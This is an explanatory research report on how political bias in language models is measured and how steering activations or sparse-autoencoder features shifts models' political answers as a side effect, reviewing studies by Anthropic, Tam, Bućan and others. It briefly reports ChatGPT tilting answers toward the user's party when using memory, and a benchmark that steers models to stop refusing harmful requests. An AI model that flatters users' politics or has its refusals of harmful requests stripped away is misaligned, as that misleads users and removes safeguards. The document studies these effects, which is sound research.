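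The older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and OpenAI reports scores about 30% lower for its GPT-5 models. Even the reference answers OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity scored above zero. Bias appeared mainly on charged questions, and charged liberal questions affected the answers more than charged conservative ones.

The main scores in both evaluations measure the size of a bias but not its direction. Suppose a model favours the left-leaning request in 2% of pairs, and after steering it favours the right-leaning request in 2%. Its even-handedness score is 98% both times, although its slant has reversed. To detect collateral steering with paired prompts, a researcher would also have to record which side got the better answer.

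### Does the format create the left lean?

Forced-choice tests usually place language models left of centre. Bućan and colleagues review several such studies. In one, Rozado found left-leaning preferences on 14 of 15 political tests given to ChatGPT. In another, Sakhawat and colleagues gave three questionnaires to 26 models, and 96.3% of the placements fell in the libertarian-left quadrant.

Tam argues that the format may create this lean. A model that must agree or disagree can't reply that both sides have good arguments, so the test may be recording a default answer rather than a political orientation. As evidence, Tam compares Llama 3.1 8B before and after alignment training, which turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. On 84 prompts, the earlier version often took sides, though not always the same side. For example, it wrote that abortion access should be a right and that Medicare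 for All would be a disaster. The later version produced balanced text on every political prompt, often listing arguments for and against.

The later version's activations had an average partisan score of 0.169, slightly on the Republican side of Tam's probe, but its text didn't lean Republican. A researcher who steers a model therefore has to measure its answers as well as its partisan score.

Other open-ended results partly support Tam. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) reports on just over 148,000 texts that six models wrote about 107 Swedish political issues. Most models often ended up near the middle of Swedish politics. Grok was the exception, especially on migration, crime and gender. The Swedish centre differs from the American one, so the same texts might not look centrist to Americans. The high scores on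 paired prompts also fit Tam's account, but a model could argue both sides equally well and still favour one when it has to choose.

Tam's account doesn't fully explain why the forced answers lean left so consistently. Tam suggests that alignment training and the framing of the questions together determine the direction, but the experiment didn't test this. Some forced-choice tests also let models avoid taking sides. The models in Bućan and colleagues' audit could answer "neutral", and without steering they did so 37.93% of the time, with rates from 6.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite to 81.6% for Qwen3.6 Max Preview. All seven models still scored on the progressive half of the social scale, and six also scored on the economic left.

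Macmillan-Scott and colleagues compared multiple-choice and open-ended scores across seven models. The scores had a correlation of 0.58 and fell on the same side of the scale in 70.6% of matched cases, so a model's apparent position depends considerably, but not entirely, on the format. The questions used slanted wording, which pushed both scores the same way, so the agreement might be weaker for neutral questions.

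Text that looks balanced can also lean through what it emphasises. In *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Algorithms+Elections Project, 2026), Princeton researchers had 160 Americans ask their own ChatGPT accounts election questions just before the November 2026 midterms. Judge models flagged an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. Yet when ChatGPT could use its memory of earlier conversations, its answers moved towards the user's party by an average of 0.10 standard deviations.

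Models do lean left on forced-choice tests, but this is weak evidence of how they write about politics when they are free to hedge. A test of collateral steering can avoid much of this dispute by measuring only the change in slant. It should still use both multiple-choice and open-ended questions, since neither format is always more sensitive. In Macmillan-Scott and colleagues' experiments, loaded terms affected multiple-choice answers more than open-ended ones in nine of ten models, while slanted premises affected open-ended answers more in eight of ten.

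### Changes that can pass for a change in slant

The share of neutral answers can fall sharply when a model is given a political persona. In a May 2026 audit, Bućan and colleagues gave seven commercial models twelve political personas, one at a time, through the system prompt. With ten repeats and an unsteered baseline, this produced 63,700 answers. Under a revolutionary economic-left persona, the share of neutral answers fell from 37.93% to 1.92%. Under the most extreme authoritarian and libertarian personas, it fell below 1%.

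The personas did move the models' political positions. But a model that only became more decisive could also appear to change its politics. Suppose a model gives 35 left-leaning, 25 right-leaning and 40 neutral answers to 100 questions, a lean of 10 points to the left. If its neutral answers then split in the same ratio as the others, it will give about 58 left-leaning and 42 right-leaning answers. The lean has grown to nearly 17 points, although the ratio of left to right hasn't changed. Researchers should therefore report all three shares, not just the average score.

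Refusals cause a similar problem. If a model gives 50 left-leaning and 50 right-leaning answers, and steering makes it refuse 20 of the questions it had answered from the right, the left-leaning share of its remaining answers rises from 50% to 62.5%. Uneven refusals do occur. When Macmillan-Scott and colleagues added short user biographies to their questions, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave usable ratings for only 59% of prompts, and it failed to answer more often when the user was conservative. Counting refusals as neutral would hide the problem. Bućan and colleagues found that their software had been doing this and changed it to treat missing answers as missing. The correction moved their main averages by at most 0.124 points.

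Grading open-ended answers introduces the judge's own errors. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a check on 250 prompts with GPT-5 as the grader. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair as even-handed when one answer was polite and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 differed most when grading Llama 4. In the main study, the two models agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time, while human raters in a similar exercise agreed 85% of the time. This agreement doesn't rule out a bias that both models share.

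In Macmillan-Scott and colleagues' study, all three judges found that slanted wording moved average scores in the expected direction in the seven main models. But the share of open-ended pairs in which loaded terms reversed the model's side ranged from 7.8% to 20.5%, depending on the judge. Steering can also change a model's style, and a judge might mistake a folksy or angry tone for a political position. The Princeton researchers used judges from two companies and didn't tell them which answers were personalised. A steering study could likewise hide the steering condition from its judges.

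Chance also moves the scores, because a model usually picks its words partly at random. If a fraction p of n independent answers lean left, the standard error of that fraction is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

If 60% of a model's answers in a 100-answer run lean one way, the standard error of that share is about 4.9 percentage points. The difference between a baseline run and a steered run, each with 100 answers, has a standard error of about 6.9 points, so even a 10-point shift could easily be chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point shift at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher would need about 1,500 answers in each condition. Using the same questions in both conditions can reduce this number. Repeating a handful of questions many times gives a precise result for those questions but doesn't show whether others would shift too. In a forced-choice test of a downloadable model,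 the researcher can avoid the noise from sampling answers by reading the probability of each permitted answer.

### What a sound test needs

The baseline should be the same model without steering, given the same questions and settings. Running this baseline twice shows how much the scores vary from run to run. The Princeton researchers did this and found that personalised answers differed from ordinary ones by 0.12 standard deviations more than two ordinary answers differed from each other, or roughly 0.1 points on a seven-point scale.

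For commercial models, the baseline also has to be recent. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) queried 12 models almost daily for about four months and found both gradual drift and abrupt shifts, some without an announced update. A fixed copy of a downloadable model avoids this problem.

Adding any vector to the activations might disturb a model, so the researcher also needs a control for that disturbance. The obvious choice is a random vector of length 1, added at the same layer and with the same strength. One random direction could overlap with politics by chance, so the test should use many. If the country music feature moves political answers no further than the random directions do, the test gives no evidence that the feature's content matters. Random directions may be too weak a control, though, because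 a model might be less sensitive to directions it rarely uses. Features for other neutral subjects, added with the same strength, would be a stricter control.

Bućan and colleagues ran a similar control for prompts. A 228-word persona without political content moved DeepSeek-Chat v3.1 by 3.94 points, while four extreme political personas of similar length moved it by an average of 37.78.

The researcher should try several strengths in both directions. At least for small pushes, a real effect will often grow with α and reverse when α changes sign, but it may not keep growing as the pushes get larger. In Bućan and colleagues' audit, five of the seven models gave less left-wing economic answers under the most radical left-wing persona than under the intermediate one.

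How far a persona moves a model also depends on where the model starts. The most extreme right-wing economic persona moved the models by an average of 52 points and the left-wing one by 38, but most of the models started on the left and had further to go to reach the right. The left-wing persona brought them closer to its target, at 7.9 points away compared with 11.5 for the right-wing one, so the larger shift doesn't show that models are easier to push to the right. A researcher who finds that a feature shifts answers further in one direction should check whether the baseline left more room on that side.

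Researchers should also test the model's general capability at each steering strength, for example with the general-knowledge exam used in Anthropic's 2024 steering experiments. If accuracy collapses, a change in the political answers may only be part of a broader decline in performance.

The political questions should cover several subjects, because a shift may occur on a subject the researcher didn't expect. In a smaller experiment, Bućan and colleagues wrote personas with views on economics and state authority but none on social tradition. Each model's position on the social scale still varied by 32 to 62 points across the personas. Part of this variation may come from the questionnaire, since its items can link the scales.

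Most of the contested questions should not mention country music, or the researcher will measure opinions about the genre. An ablation test also needs texts in which the feature is active. Neutral prompts, such as asking how to cook a steak, show whether steering brings politics into unrelated answers.

The last problem is to separate a political shift from a loss of coherence. In a test with two equally likely options, random answers lean left 50% of the time. If steering makes a fraction λ of the answers random, the left-leaning share changes from p to

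p' = (1 − λ)p + λ/2

For a model that starts at 70%, this looks like a move to the right. Distinguishing the two explanations requires looking at individual questions rather than the average. In this invented example, the unsteered model leans left on 80% of the questions and right on the other 20%. The percentages below are shares of left-leaning answers.

| Questions | Unsteered | Half the answers random | Shift of 10 points to the right |
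|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline leans left | 80% | 65% | 70% |
| Baseline leans right | 30% | 40% | 20% |
| All questions | 70% | 60% | 60% |

The overall result is 60% in both cases, but random answers move the questions in the second row to the left, while a political shift moves them to the right. The researcher should sort the questions with one baseline run and measure the change against a second baseline run. Otherwise, questions that looked extreme by chance in the first run would seem to move towards the middle even if steering had no effect.

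## How often neutral features are active alongside partisan content

No published study appears to have counted what share of a model's neutral features tend to be active alongside contested or partisan content. The closest evidence comes from a detailed study of one small model's internals, research on which everyday words and subjects reveal people's politics, and scattered examples of individual features. The meaning of any such rate would depend heavily on how researchers measured it.

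### Measuring co-activation

Suppose a researcher runs 10,000 texts through a model. A date feature is active on 2% of them (200 texts), a feature for a contested topic such as abortion is active on 1% (100 texts), and both are active on 0.1% (10 texts). These numbers are invented. If the features were unrelated, they would coincide on about 2 texts. They coincide on five times as many, and this ratio is the lift:

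lift = P(A and B) / (P(A) × P(B)) = 0.001 / (0.02 × 0.01) = 5

The lift is 5, but 190 of the 200 date texts (95%) don't activate the abortion feature. Both figures are correct, so the link can look strong or weak if a researcher reports only one of them.

Lift has no fixed maximum and can become very large for rare features. Normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI) rescales it to run from −1, for features that are never active together, to 1, for features that are only ever active together. Zero means the features are active independently of each other.

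NPMI = log(lift) / −log P(A and B)

The example gives an NPMI of 0.23. A third measure, the phi coefficient, is the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no variables:

φ = (P(A and B) − P(A)P(B)) / √(P(A)(1 − P(A))P(B)(1 − P(B)))

Here φ is only 0.057. It can reach 1 only if both features are active equally often, so even if the date feature were active on all 100 abortion texts, φ would be just 0.70.

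The invented pair's φ of 0.057 is about 25 times the average size of φ in a dictionary of features for GPT-2 large, an older OpenAI model. *MetaSAEs* (Levinson, 2026) measured φ for all of the roughly 209 million pairs of features in that dictionary and found an average of about 0.0023, ignoring sign. The comparison is rough because Levinson counted features active on the same token, while the example counts whole texts.

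Co-occurrence rates depend heavily on whether you count single tokens or longer stretches of text. If two unrelated features are each active on a random 0.1% of tokens, they coincide on about one token in a million. In a stretch of 256 tokens, the unit that Li and colleagues used, each has a 23% chance of appearing at least once, so both appear in about 5% of stretches by chance. Li and colleagues compared five measures of co-occurrence and found that φ best matched how features are arranged in space.

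All these measures can be misleading when features are rare. If two features are each active on only one text, and by chance it is the same text, NPMI and φ both equal 1. The measures also don't measure political slant. To do that, a researcher would have to compare how often the date feature is active in similar texts from each side.

### Partisan features on neutral prompts

Tam came closest to observing this directly in *The Neutral Mask*. Tam trained an SAE on layer-18 activations from 190,491 tweets by members of Congress. The SAE has 32,768 features but keeps only the 64 most active for each text and sets the rest to zero, a design known as TopK. Tam needed this limit because an earlier attempt, reported in *The Amplifying Mirror*, had left more than 27,000 features active per activation on average.

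Tam ranked the features by how much they helped a classifier tell the parties apart, then read the 30 tweets that most strongly activated each top feature. Five of these features had recognisable political content. Three were Republican, covering attacks on Joe Biden, general opposition to Democrats, and crime and inflation. Two were Democratic, covering progressive legislation and social justice, especially on abortion and guns.

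Tam then checked whether these features were active in Llama 3.1 8B, before and after alignment training, on the study's 84 prompts, which ranged from contested issues to everyday subjects. Before alignment training, the social justice feature (12677) was active on six prompts. Three were about abortion, Planned Parenthood and the American Civil Liberties Union, and the other three were about eating a healthy breakfast, saving for retirement and buying a car.

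This is a clear case of a partisan feature firing on neutral text, but it involves only three prompts, and Tam notes that the feature seemed to fire more weakly on consumer subjects. The firing may also be an artifact of the SAE's design. The SAE describes every text with 64 features, all learned from politicians' tweets, so it has to describe a text about breakfast with the closest features it has, even if none fits well. Running the same prompts through an SAE trained on general text would help to test this, but Tam did not do so.

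After alignment training, all five political features had zero activation on all 84 prompts. The model also used far fewer features across all the prompts, 244 compared with 706 before, and on a typical prompt the two versions shared only 18 of their 64 active features. Tam stresses that the political features were at zero, not just weaker. But a TopK SAE sets every feature outside the strongest 64 to zero, so a weakly active feature looks the same as an inactive one. The result shows that alignment training pushed these features out of the top 64 on these prompts, though they may still have been weakly active.

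### A format that looks Republican

Tam also used the SAE to find out where the aligned model's slightly Republican average score of 0.169 came from. If w is the partisan direction and ε is the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct, the score splits into three parts:

s = b·w + Σ fᵢ(h)(dᵢ·w) + ε·w

| Part of the score | Average over 84 prompts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The SAE's constant, b·w | 0.114 | 68% |
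| Active features | 0.041 | 24% |
| Reconstruction error, ε·w | 0.013 | 8% |

The constant is the same for every prompt, so it contains no information about a prompt's content. Tam attributes it to the training data, arguing that it reflects where congressional tweets fall on the partisan scale. This can't be the whole explanation, because the average for all tweets must lie between the Democratic average of −0.086 and the Republican average of 0.080, and the constant's 0.114 is above both. An SAE can divide its reconstruction between the constant and the features in different ways, so another SAE trained on the same tweets might have given the constant a smaller share.

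The features' contributions to the score largely cancel out. On a typical prompt, about 34 features pushed the score towards the Republican end by a total of 0.232, and about 30 pushed it the other way by a total of 0.191. None of the five political features was involved. The error term is small and has no clear meaning.

Feature 32143 was the largest single contributor, leading on every prompt except one about cooking steak. Tam read the 20 tweets that activated it most and found that they shared a format of numbered items, lettered sub-points, and citations of sources and statistics. Their subjects varied, including the withdrawal from Afghanistan, civil rights and fentanyl, but 18 of the 20 tweets came from Republicans.

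Feature 32143 accounts for only about 14% of the whole Republican push of 0.232, although it makes up 79% of the net contribution from features. Its direction is close to neutral, even though the tweets that activate it are heavily Republican. Tam gives its overlap with the partisan direction as 0.027, not far above the 0.016 typical of two random directions. A study that measured only the feature's direction could therefore reach the opposite conclusion from one that measured only which tweets activate it.

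The training data can explain why a numbered list looks partisan. Suppose, as a made-up example, that 5% of Republican tweets and 1% of Democratic tweets use numbered points, and that the parties tweet equally often. Then 83% of the numbered tweets are Republican. People also use numbered lists for recipes, manuals and homework, but an SAE trained only on congressional tweets has no such examples in its data. When the aligned model prepares one of its usual structured answers, on any subject, it therefore activates a feature whose known examples are mostly Republican. Tam reaches the same conclusion and doesn't count the feature's contribution as a political signal. When Tam steered the aligned model along this feature, its answers stayed balanced.

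The partisan scale also seems to transfer poorly from tweets to other text. The average prompt in Tam's set, which included questions about cooking and evolution, scored 0.169, more Republican than the average Republican tweet. The party split for feature 32143 is uncertain too, because Tam looked only at its 20 strongest examples, and those tweets could have come from a few accounts that often use numbered lists.

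### What everyday subjects reveal

A model can learn a link between a neutral subject and a party only if the link exists in text. Lee and colleagues had language models guess people's party from what they wrote, and the results show which subjects have such links. Besides Reddit, they used Debate.org, a debating site where 3,511 users had stated their party and every debate had one of 23 topic labels.

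GPT-4o inferred Debate.org users' political leanings almost as well from their religious debates (F1 score of 0.742) as from their political ones (0.750). Its scores were lower for science (0.698) and health (0.687). Topics that were easier for GPT-4o also tended to be easier for Llama 3.1 8B, with a correlation of 0.76 on Debate.org and 0.84 on Reddit. A single co-activation rate for the whole feature dictionary would therefore probably hide large differences between subjects.

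Lee and colleagues found that topics on Debate.org were easier when their language resembled that of political debates (a correlation of 0.57) and when they attracted the same users as politics (0.63). The second result suggests that a subject may carry partisan signals because of who discusses it. These two explanations for the differences between topics are hard to separate, since people who often argue about politics may use its vocabulary when they discuss other subjects.

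The researchers also scored individual words by how confident GPT-4o was, on average, about the texts containing them. Words such as "penny", "foods", "space" and "car" scored low, while "tax", "abortion", "climate" and "boomer" scored high. Democrats used "Taylor Swift", "EV" and "Rivian" (an electric car maker) much more than Republicans did. Both parties used "abortion" and "minimum wage" about equally, but GPT-4o was still confident about those texts, presumably because the surrounding words showed which side the writer was on.

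So a model's Rivian feature could be more politically slanted than its minimum wage feature, even though only the minimum wage is a contested policy. Counting how often each feature is active alongside contested topics would flag the minimum wage feature but miss the Rivian one.

These word scores are averages over whole texts, so a harmless word can score high just because it appears near revealing ones. Lee and colleagues partly addressed this by using classifiers to remove texts that might contain explicit politics. The models could still predict party well from the remaining texts.

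A single text gives only weak evidence of its author's politics. GPT-4o had an F1 score of 0.624 on single Reddit texts, each of which combined all of a user's comments in one community. Llama 3.1 8B, the model that Tam studied, scored 0.534, barely better than guessing. Accuracy rose when the researchers pooled many texts by the same person. Similarly, a neutral feature could have a real partisan association that is almost impossible to detect in any one text.

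### Searching for unexpected pairs

Researchers can also use SAEs to find such associations without guessing them first. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun et al., 2026) ran texts through Llama 3.3 70B and recorded which of 65,536 SAE features were active anywhere in each text. It then calculated the NPMI of every pair of features and kept those with a high NPMI but dissimilar labels. This removed obvious matches such as "dog" and "pet".

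To test the method, the researchers hid ten generated texts with chosen patterns among 990 ordinary ones. One pattern was conservative economic opinion written in an academic tone. The search found both hidden links, between economics and academic style and between economics and conservatism. A language model given the same texts to search for correlations found the hidden patterns only some of the time, and its results changed when the researchers shuffled the texts.

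The search can therefore find a link between a neutral style and a political position, at least when someone has planted a strong link. In 5,000 real internet comments, it found that features for offensive language co-occurred with features for race, gender and religion. In 5,000 documents from the Pile, a large public collection of text, the examples were less political. For example, question-and-answer features co-occurred with software features because the Pile includes many pages from a programming help site.

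This search would probably miss weaker links. One of its tests kept only pairs with an NPMI above 0.6. For two features that are active together on 0.1% of texts, that requires a lift of more than 63, while the date and abortion features in the earlier example had a lift of 5. The link between country music and conservatism, which surveys suggest is weak, might well fall below the cut-off.

Jiang and colleagues also showed that a model can learn an accidental pairing from its training data. In the data used to train Tulu-3, an open model built on Llama 3.1 8B, they found that features for mathematics and lists in the prompts tended to occur with a feature for hope in the answers. Many of the mathematical answers contained the phrase "I hope it is correct". Tulu-3 learned to write this phrase, even on some programming questions that had several parts and mentioned a character. Llama's own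 instruction-tuned version never did. This pairing isn't political, but a model could learn to associate a neutral format with political content in the same way.

Researchers have begun to check training data for such pairings before using it. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) used SAE features to find which concepts separate preferred answers from rejected ones in a dataset for alignment training. Their targets included excessive styling, flattery and weakened safeguards. The same comparison could show whether preferred answers on neutral subjects contain more of one party's language than rejected ones.

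### Dates, places and the trouble with labels

No one seems to have published a study that checks the strongest examples of date, year or place features for political content. The evidence that dates carry political associations is indirect. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) used 29 phrases to indicate particular years without naming them, including Edward Snowden's revelations about surveillance for 2013 and the presidential campaign won by Trump for both 2016 and 2024. The researchers chose these phrases, so they don't show how a model represents a year. But if someone built a direction for 2016 by averaging activations over phrases like these, that direction would also partly represent Trump.

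A count across a whole dictionary would need automatic labels, because nobody can read the examples for tens of thousands of features. A language model usually writes these labels, which are short descriptions based on some of the texts that activate each feature. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) tested such labels on public SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, which have about 32,000 features per layer.

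Some labels were accurate. One coffee feature was active on coffee words in English, German and Japanese, and features for sadness and for lists also matched their labels. But a feature labelled "references to coffee" responded to the letters "coff", so it was also active on "coffin", and one labelled as being about Morocco responded to "mor", including in "morals". In a co-activation count, that second error could make Morocco appear linked to debates about morality.

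Labels were also a poor guide to the differences between similar features. Layer 18 had five coffee features with different descriptions, such as coffee culture, or wine and coffee. Ronge and colleagues wrote ten words or phrases to suit each description. The matching feature was the most active for only two of the five sets. The wine and coffee feature did not activate on the word "coffee" alone, but it did on "cup of poison".

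Two of their other findings show how a careless count could go wrong. One feature, labelled as discussion of climate change, was active on 96.67% of all tokens. A count that relied on this label would find a contested topic alongside nearly every date, recipe and football score. Calculating lift would reveal the mistake, because a feature that common can't have a lift above about 1.03 with any other feature. Another feature, labelled as numerical data about years and historical events, was strongly active on the special token that marks the start of every text. A count of the texts in which it was active would include all of them unless the researcher left that token out.

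Ronge and colleagues chose their examples by hand, so their results don't give a general error rate for labels. They do show that a label is a hypothesis to check, especially when it leads to a surprising conclusion.

Even an accurate label describes only what activates a feature. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) tested whether it also predicts what the feature does. In the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B, they took a feature whose strongest examples were statements such as "as an AI, I don't have feelings". Without steering, 97.2% of the model's answers to questions about its interests contained such a disclaimer. Moderate steering against the feature lowered this share to 61.1%, as the label would suggest. But the model also referred to itself as "we" in every answer, up from 5.6% without steering. The text remained fluent, so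 the change wasn't caused by a general breakdown in the model's output.

This may be uncommon. In Qwen3-1.7B, a similar feature made the model sound like a contemplative philosopher, but only 12 of 96 answers were free of repetition, and a screen of the 50 top-ranked features found no other clean case. The screen may have missed some because repetition set in so early in that model. For politics, this kind of effect means that a feature labelled "country music" might be active only on country music and still affect the output in ways none of its examples suggest.

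### Counting across a whole dictionary

The rate also depends on which SAE the researcher uses, so better labels alone would not settle it. A claim that 10% of neutral features are entangled would mean little without naming the SAE. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) compared nine SAEs for a small model that differed only in their random starting point, and about 35% of features appeared in just one of them. Features that were often active were the most likely to recur. The training method also affects how many interpretable features are found. In *ScopeSAE*, Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026) found 5,319 with their method and 2,916 with a standard TopK SAE, although both dictionaries had 16,384 entries.

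An average over many features may be more stable across SAEs than any list of them. When Levinson trained four SAEs in the same way, the average size of φ hardly changed between them. If this holds for neutral and political features, researchers might agree on an overall rate but disagree about which features account for it.

More seriously, the count can miss the strongest entanglement. *A is for Absorption* (2024) studied pairs of features where one implies the other. For example, the word "short" implies a word starting with S. The SAE may fold the general feature into the specific one, so the general feature stays inactive when it should be active. A general feature for partisan politics could similarly be inactive on texts about immigration, because the immigration feature already includes it. Dates in those texts would then seem unrelated to partisan politics.

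*From Approximation to Emergence* points out that an SAE can't reliably separate two concepts that always occur together. If both concepts share a single feature, counting how often pairs of features co-activate won't reveal the link between them. Levinson cites earlier work in which an "Einstein" feature broke down into parts for scientist, German and famous person. A feature for a city might contain a political part in the same way. Comparing the feature's direction with a partisan direction might reveal it.

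A useful count would start from an SAE trained on general text, since one trained on politicians' tweets can associate even numbered lists with Republicans. The researcher would choose the neutral features before seeing any results, check their labels on new texts, and measure both their lift with contested topics and their balance between the parties. Testing 10,000 neutral features against 200 contested ones would involve 2 million pairs, and the usual 5% threshold would flag about 100,000 of them by chance even if no real link existed. The researcher would therefore need a much stricter threshold and a second collection of texts to check the pairs that passed it.

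## Steering features chosen for another purpose

Researchers can't tell what amplifying a feature will do by counting which features are active together. In October 2024, Anthropic published an early systematic study of these effects in Claude 3 Sonnet. The company had already shown that amplifying the Golden Gate Bridge feature made the model talk about the bridge. The new study measured how steering a feature changed the model's scores on standard tests, including tests on seemingly unrelated subjects.

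### Spillover between political subjects

The researchers chose 29 features, most of them related to social bias or political ideology, and added each one's direction at nine strengths, called steering factors (α), between −20 and 20. The model answered each question ten times at each strength. Accuracy on the general-knowledge exam stayed stable between −5 and 5 for every feature, and a medical exam gave similar results, so the researchers measured political effects only in that range.

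In an example from *Appendix to “Evaluating Feature Steering”* (Durmus, 2024), the prompt asked the model to complete a sentence about asking a nurse a question. Without steering, the model offered versions with "he" and with "she". With a gender bias feature at a steering strength of 5, it wrote "she" and commented that nursing has historically been female-dominated. At a strength of 12, it talked about elementary school teachers instead.

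The political test consisted of multiple-choice opinion questions on abortion and immigration. The table shows how the model's choices changed, in percentage points, as the researchers raised the steering factor. A dash means Anthropic's main text gives no figure.

| Feature in Claude 3 Sonnet | Anti-abortion choices | Anti-immigration choices |
|---|---|---|
| Opposition to abortion | +50 | +21.6 |
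| Left-wing ideologies | −47 | about −25 |
| Political neutrality | +18 | +24 |
| Immigration | – | +3.9 |
| Awareness of discrimination | – | −25 |

These changes are presumably larger than the change a user would see between the unsteered model and a steered one. The figures for immigration and for opposition to abortion, for example, compare a factor of −5 with a factor of 5, so they measure the difference between suppressing a feature and amplifying it.

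Steering the abortion feature had more than five times the effect on immigration answers that steering the immigration feature had, although the abortion feature did not appear to be active on text about immigration. Counting how often the two features were active together would therefore not have revealed the link. In American politics, people who oppose abortion often oppose immigration too, and the model may have learned this pattern.

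According to Durmus, the immigration feature activates on the idea of immigrants taking jobs from native workers. An article rebutting that idea would mention it too, so the feature may detect the argument without favouring either side, which would help explain its weak effect. The 3.9-point change could also be partly noise, since Anthropic acknowledges that sampling only ten answers per question made its results fluctuate.

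The discrimination feature is closer to one a developer might steer for a non-political reason. Amplifying it to make Claude less prejudiced would also have moved its immigration answers to the left by up to 25 points. Anthropic suggests the model may have become more sensitive to discriminatory answers when discussing immigration.

Steering a feature can also affect other subjects more than its own. On a multiple-choice test of social stereotypes, amplifying the feature for awareness of gender bias raised the model's gender bias score by 10 points and its age bias score by 13. Gender bias rose despite the feature's label, which described only what activates the feature.

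### A move to the right, or to chance?

Amplifying the political neutrality feature raised anti-abortion choices from 32% to 50%. This could be a move to the right or a move toward neutrality, since Anthropic treats 50% as the neutral result. A model guessing between the two options would also choose the anti-abortion one 50% of the time.

Under the formula for random answers in a two-option test, p' = (1 − λ)p + λ/2, randomness alone could move the abortion result from 32% to 50% only if λ were 1, meaning the model answered every abortion question at random. Randomness alone could explain the 24-point rise in anti-immigration choices only if they started at 26% or lower, because the same rise from a higher starting point would pass 50%.

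The political answers were completely random at these strengths, but accuracy on the two exams held up. Steering the feature therefore probably removed the model's preference between the political answers and left its factual knowledge intact, rather than breaking the model. The model still has to choose an answer in a forced-choice test, and without a preference its choices could split about evenly.

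Anthropic's published averages can't distinguish between these explanations, but sorting the questions by the model's unsteered answers would help. Until someone does this, the result is weak evidence that the neutrality feature leans right.

The same problem would affect a test of a country music feature. Most models score left of center on forced-choice tests before steering, so steering any feature that makes a model less opinionated will seem to move it to the right.

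### Prompts had similar side effects

To test whether this spillover is specific to steering, Anthropic also tried to influence the model with prompts, and Durmus reports the results. The researchers told the model what it believed about abortion in five prompts and about immigration in five others, then measured its answers on both subjects.

| View given in the prompt | Anti-abortion choices (%) | Anti-immigration choices (%) |
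|---|---|---|
| Strongly for abortion rights | 13.05 | 40.85 |
| Generally for abortion rights | 12.8 | 16.3 |
| Mixed feelings about abortion | 46.5 | 34.2 |
| Generally against abortion | 83.0 | 51.45 |
| Strongly against abortion | 68.05 | 48.45 |
| Strongly for immigration | 38.7 | 6.4 |
| Generally for immigration | 29.6 | 4.3 |
| Balanced view of immigration | 50.65 | 24.2 |
| Cautious about immigration | 51.85 | 51.9 |
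| Strongly against immigration | 51.0 | 55.2 |

The moderate prompts produced about as much spillover, in proportion, as steering did. Switching from the prompt generally for abortion to the one generally against it raised anti-abortion choices by 70 points and anti-immigration choices by 35, or half as much. With the moderate immigration prompts, the change on abortion was 47% of the change on immigration. When the researchers steered with the abortion feature, the change on immigration was 43% of the change on abortion.

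The strongly worded prompts had smaller side effects, at 14% of the intended effect for abortion and 25% for immigration. They also produced some odd results. For example, the model was less likely to choose anti-abortion answers when the prompt described strong opposition to abortion than when it described general opposition. Anthropic calls the comparison preliminary, and with only five prompts per subject, the results could depend heavily on the exact wording.

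Even so, the results suggest that the spillover isn't just a flaw in SAE features. A plain English description of someone's views on abortion changed the model's answers on immigration, perhaps because the model inferred what else such a person would believe.

Some of the changes in the table may just be shifts toward chance (50%), though. The balanced, cautious and strongly opposed immigration prompts all produced between 50% and 52% anti-abortion choices. If opposition to immigration had moved the abortion answers to the right, the strongly opposed prompt should have moved them furthest. It seems more likely that the model split its answers about evenly because it had no instruction about abortion.

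### Steering against hallucination

Anthropic listed several methods it hadn't tried, including ablation and steering only under certain conditions. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) tested both in *SteeringControl*, a benchmark they later expanded and renamed SteeringSafety. In the expanded version, they steered Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B to stop refusing harmful requests, to hallucinate less, or to show less demographic bias. After each intervention, they also had the model respond to 750 political items by agreeing with either a left-leaning or a right-leaning opinion.

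Siu and colleagues found the directions without an SAE, by comparing the model's activations on contrasting examples, such as correct and incorrect answers to the same question. In three of their five methods, they took the difference between the two groups' average activations. In the other two, they found the direction of greatest variation, either in the activations themselves or in the differences between random pairs of them.

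The methods also differed in how they applied the direction. Three added it to the activations, with a strength chosen from the whole numbers between −3 and 3. One ablated it. The last, ACE, removed the direction and then put back a fixed amount:

h' = h − (h·d)d + (m·d)d

Here m is the average activation of the negative examples, such as the incorrect answers. The partisan score then changes by

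Δs = (m·d − h·d)(d·w)

Like steering, and unlike ordinary ablation, ACE can change the score of a text where h·d is zero, because it sets h·d to the same value for every text.

For each method, the researchers searched for the layer and strength that best changed the target behaviour. In the standard setting, they discarded any combination that altered the model's predictions too much on ordinary instructions. They did not use political answers in the search, so any change in slant was collateral steering.

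The largest political shifts the researchers report followed steering against hallucination. One version of the work gives a range from 28% to the left to 25% to the right, while the abstract on the ICML conference's website, also by Siu and colleagues, gives 19% to the left and 21% to the right. The shifts were largest when the researchers left out the check on ordinary instructions and targeted answers that contradicted a supplied text. Under those conditions, Gemma-2-2B moved left and Llama-3.1-8B moved right.

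Chance is unlikely to explain shifts of this size. With 750 items, the standard error of a difference between two independent runs is at most about 2.6 points, and it would usually be smaller if both runs used the same items. But the published ranges give the most extreme results from many combinations of model, method and setting, so a typical shift was smaller.

Another weakness is that the political measure doesn't always reflect what the models wrote. In the standard setting, 66.7% of Llama-3.1-8B's political answers and 35.1% of Gemma-2-2B's weren't valid choices, compared with 0.1% for Qwen-2.5-7B. Siu and colleagues therefore ignored the written answers and recorded whichever of the two permitted answers had the higher probability. This avoids mistaking a formatting problem for a political shift, but a user of the steered Llama model would often have seen something other than the recorded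 answer.

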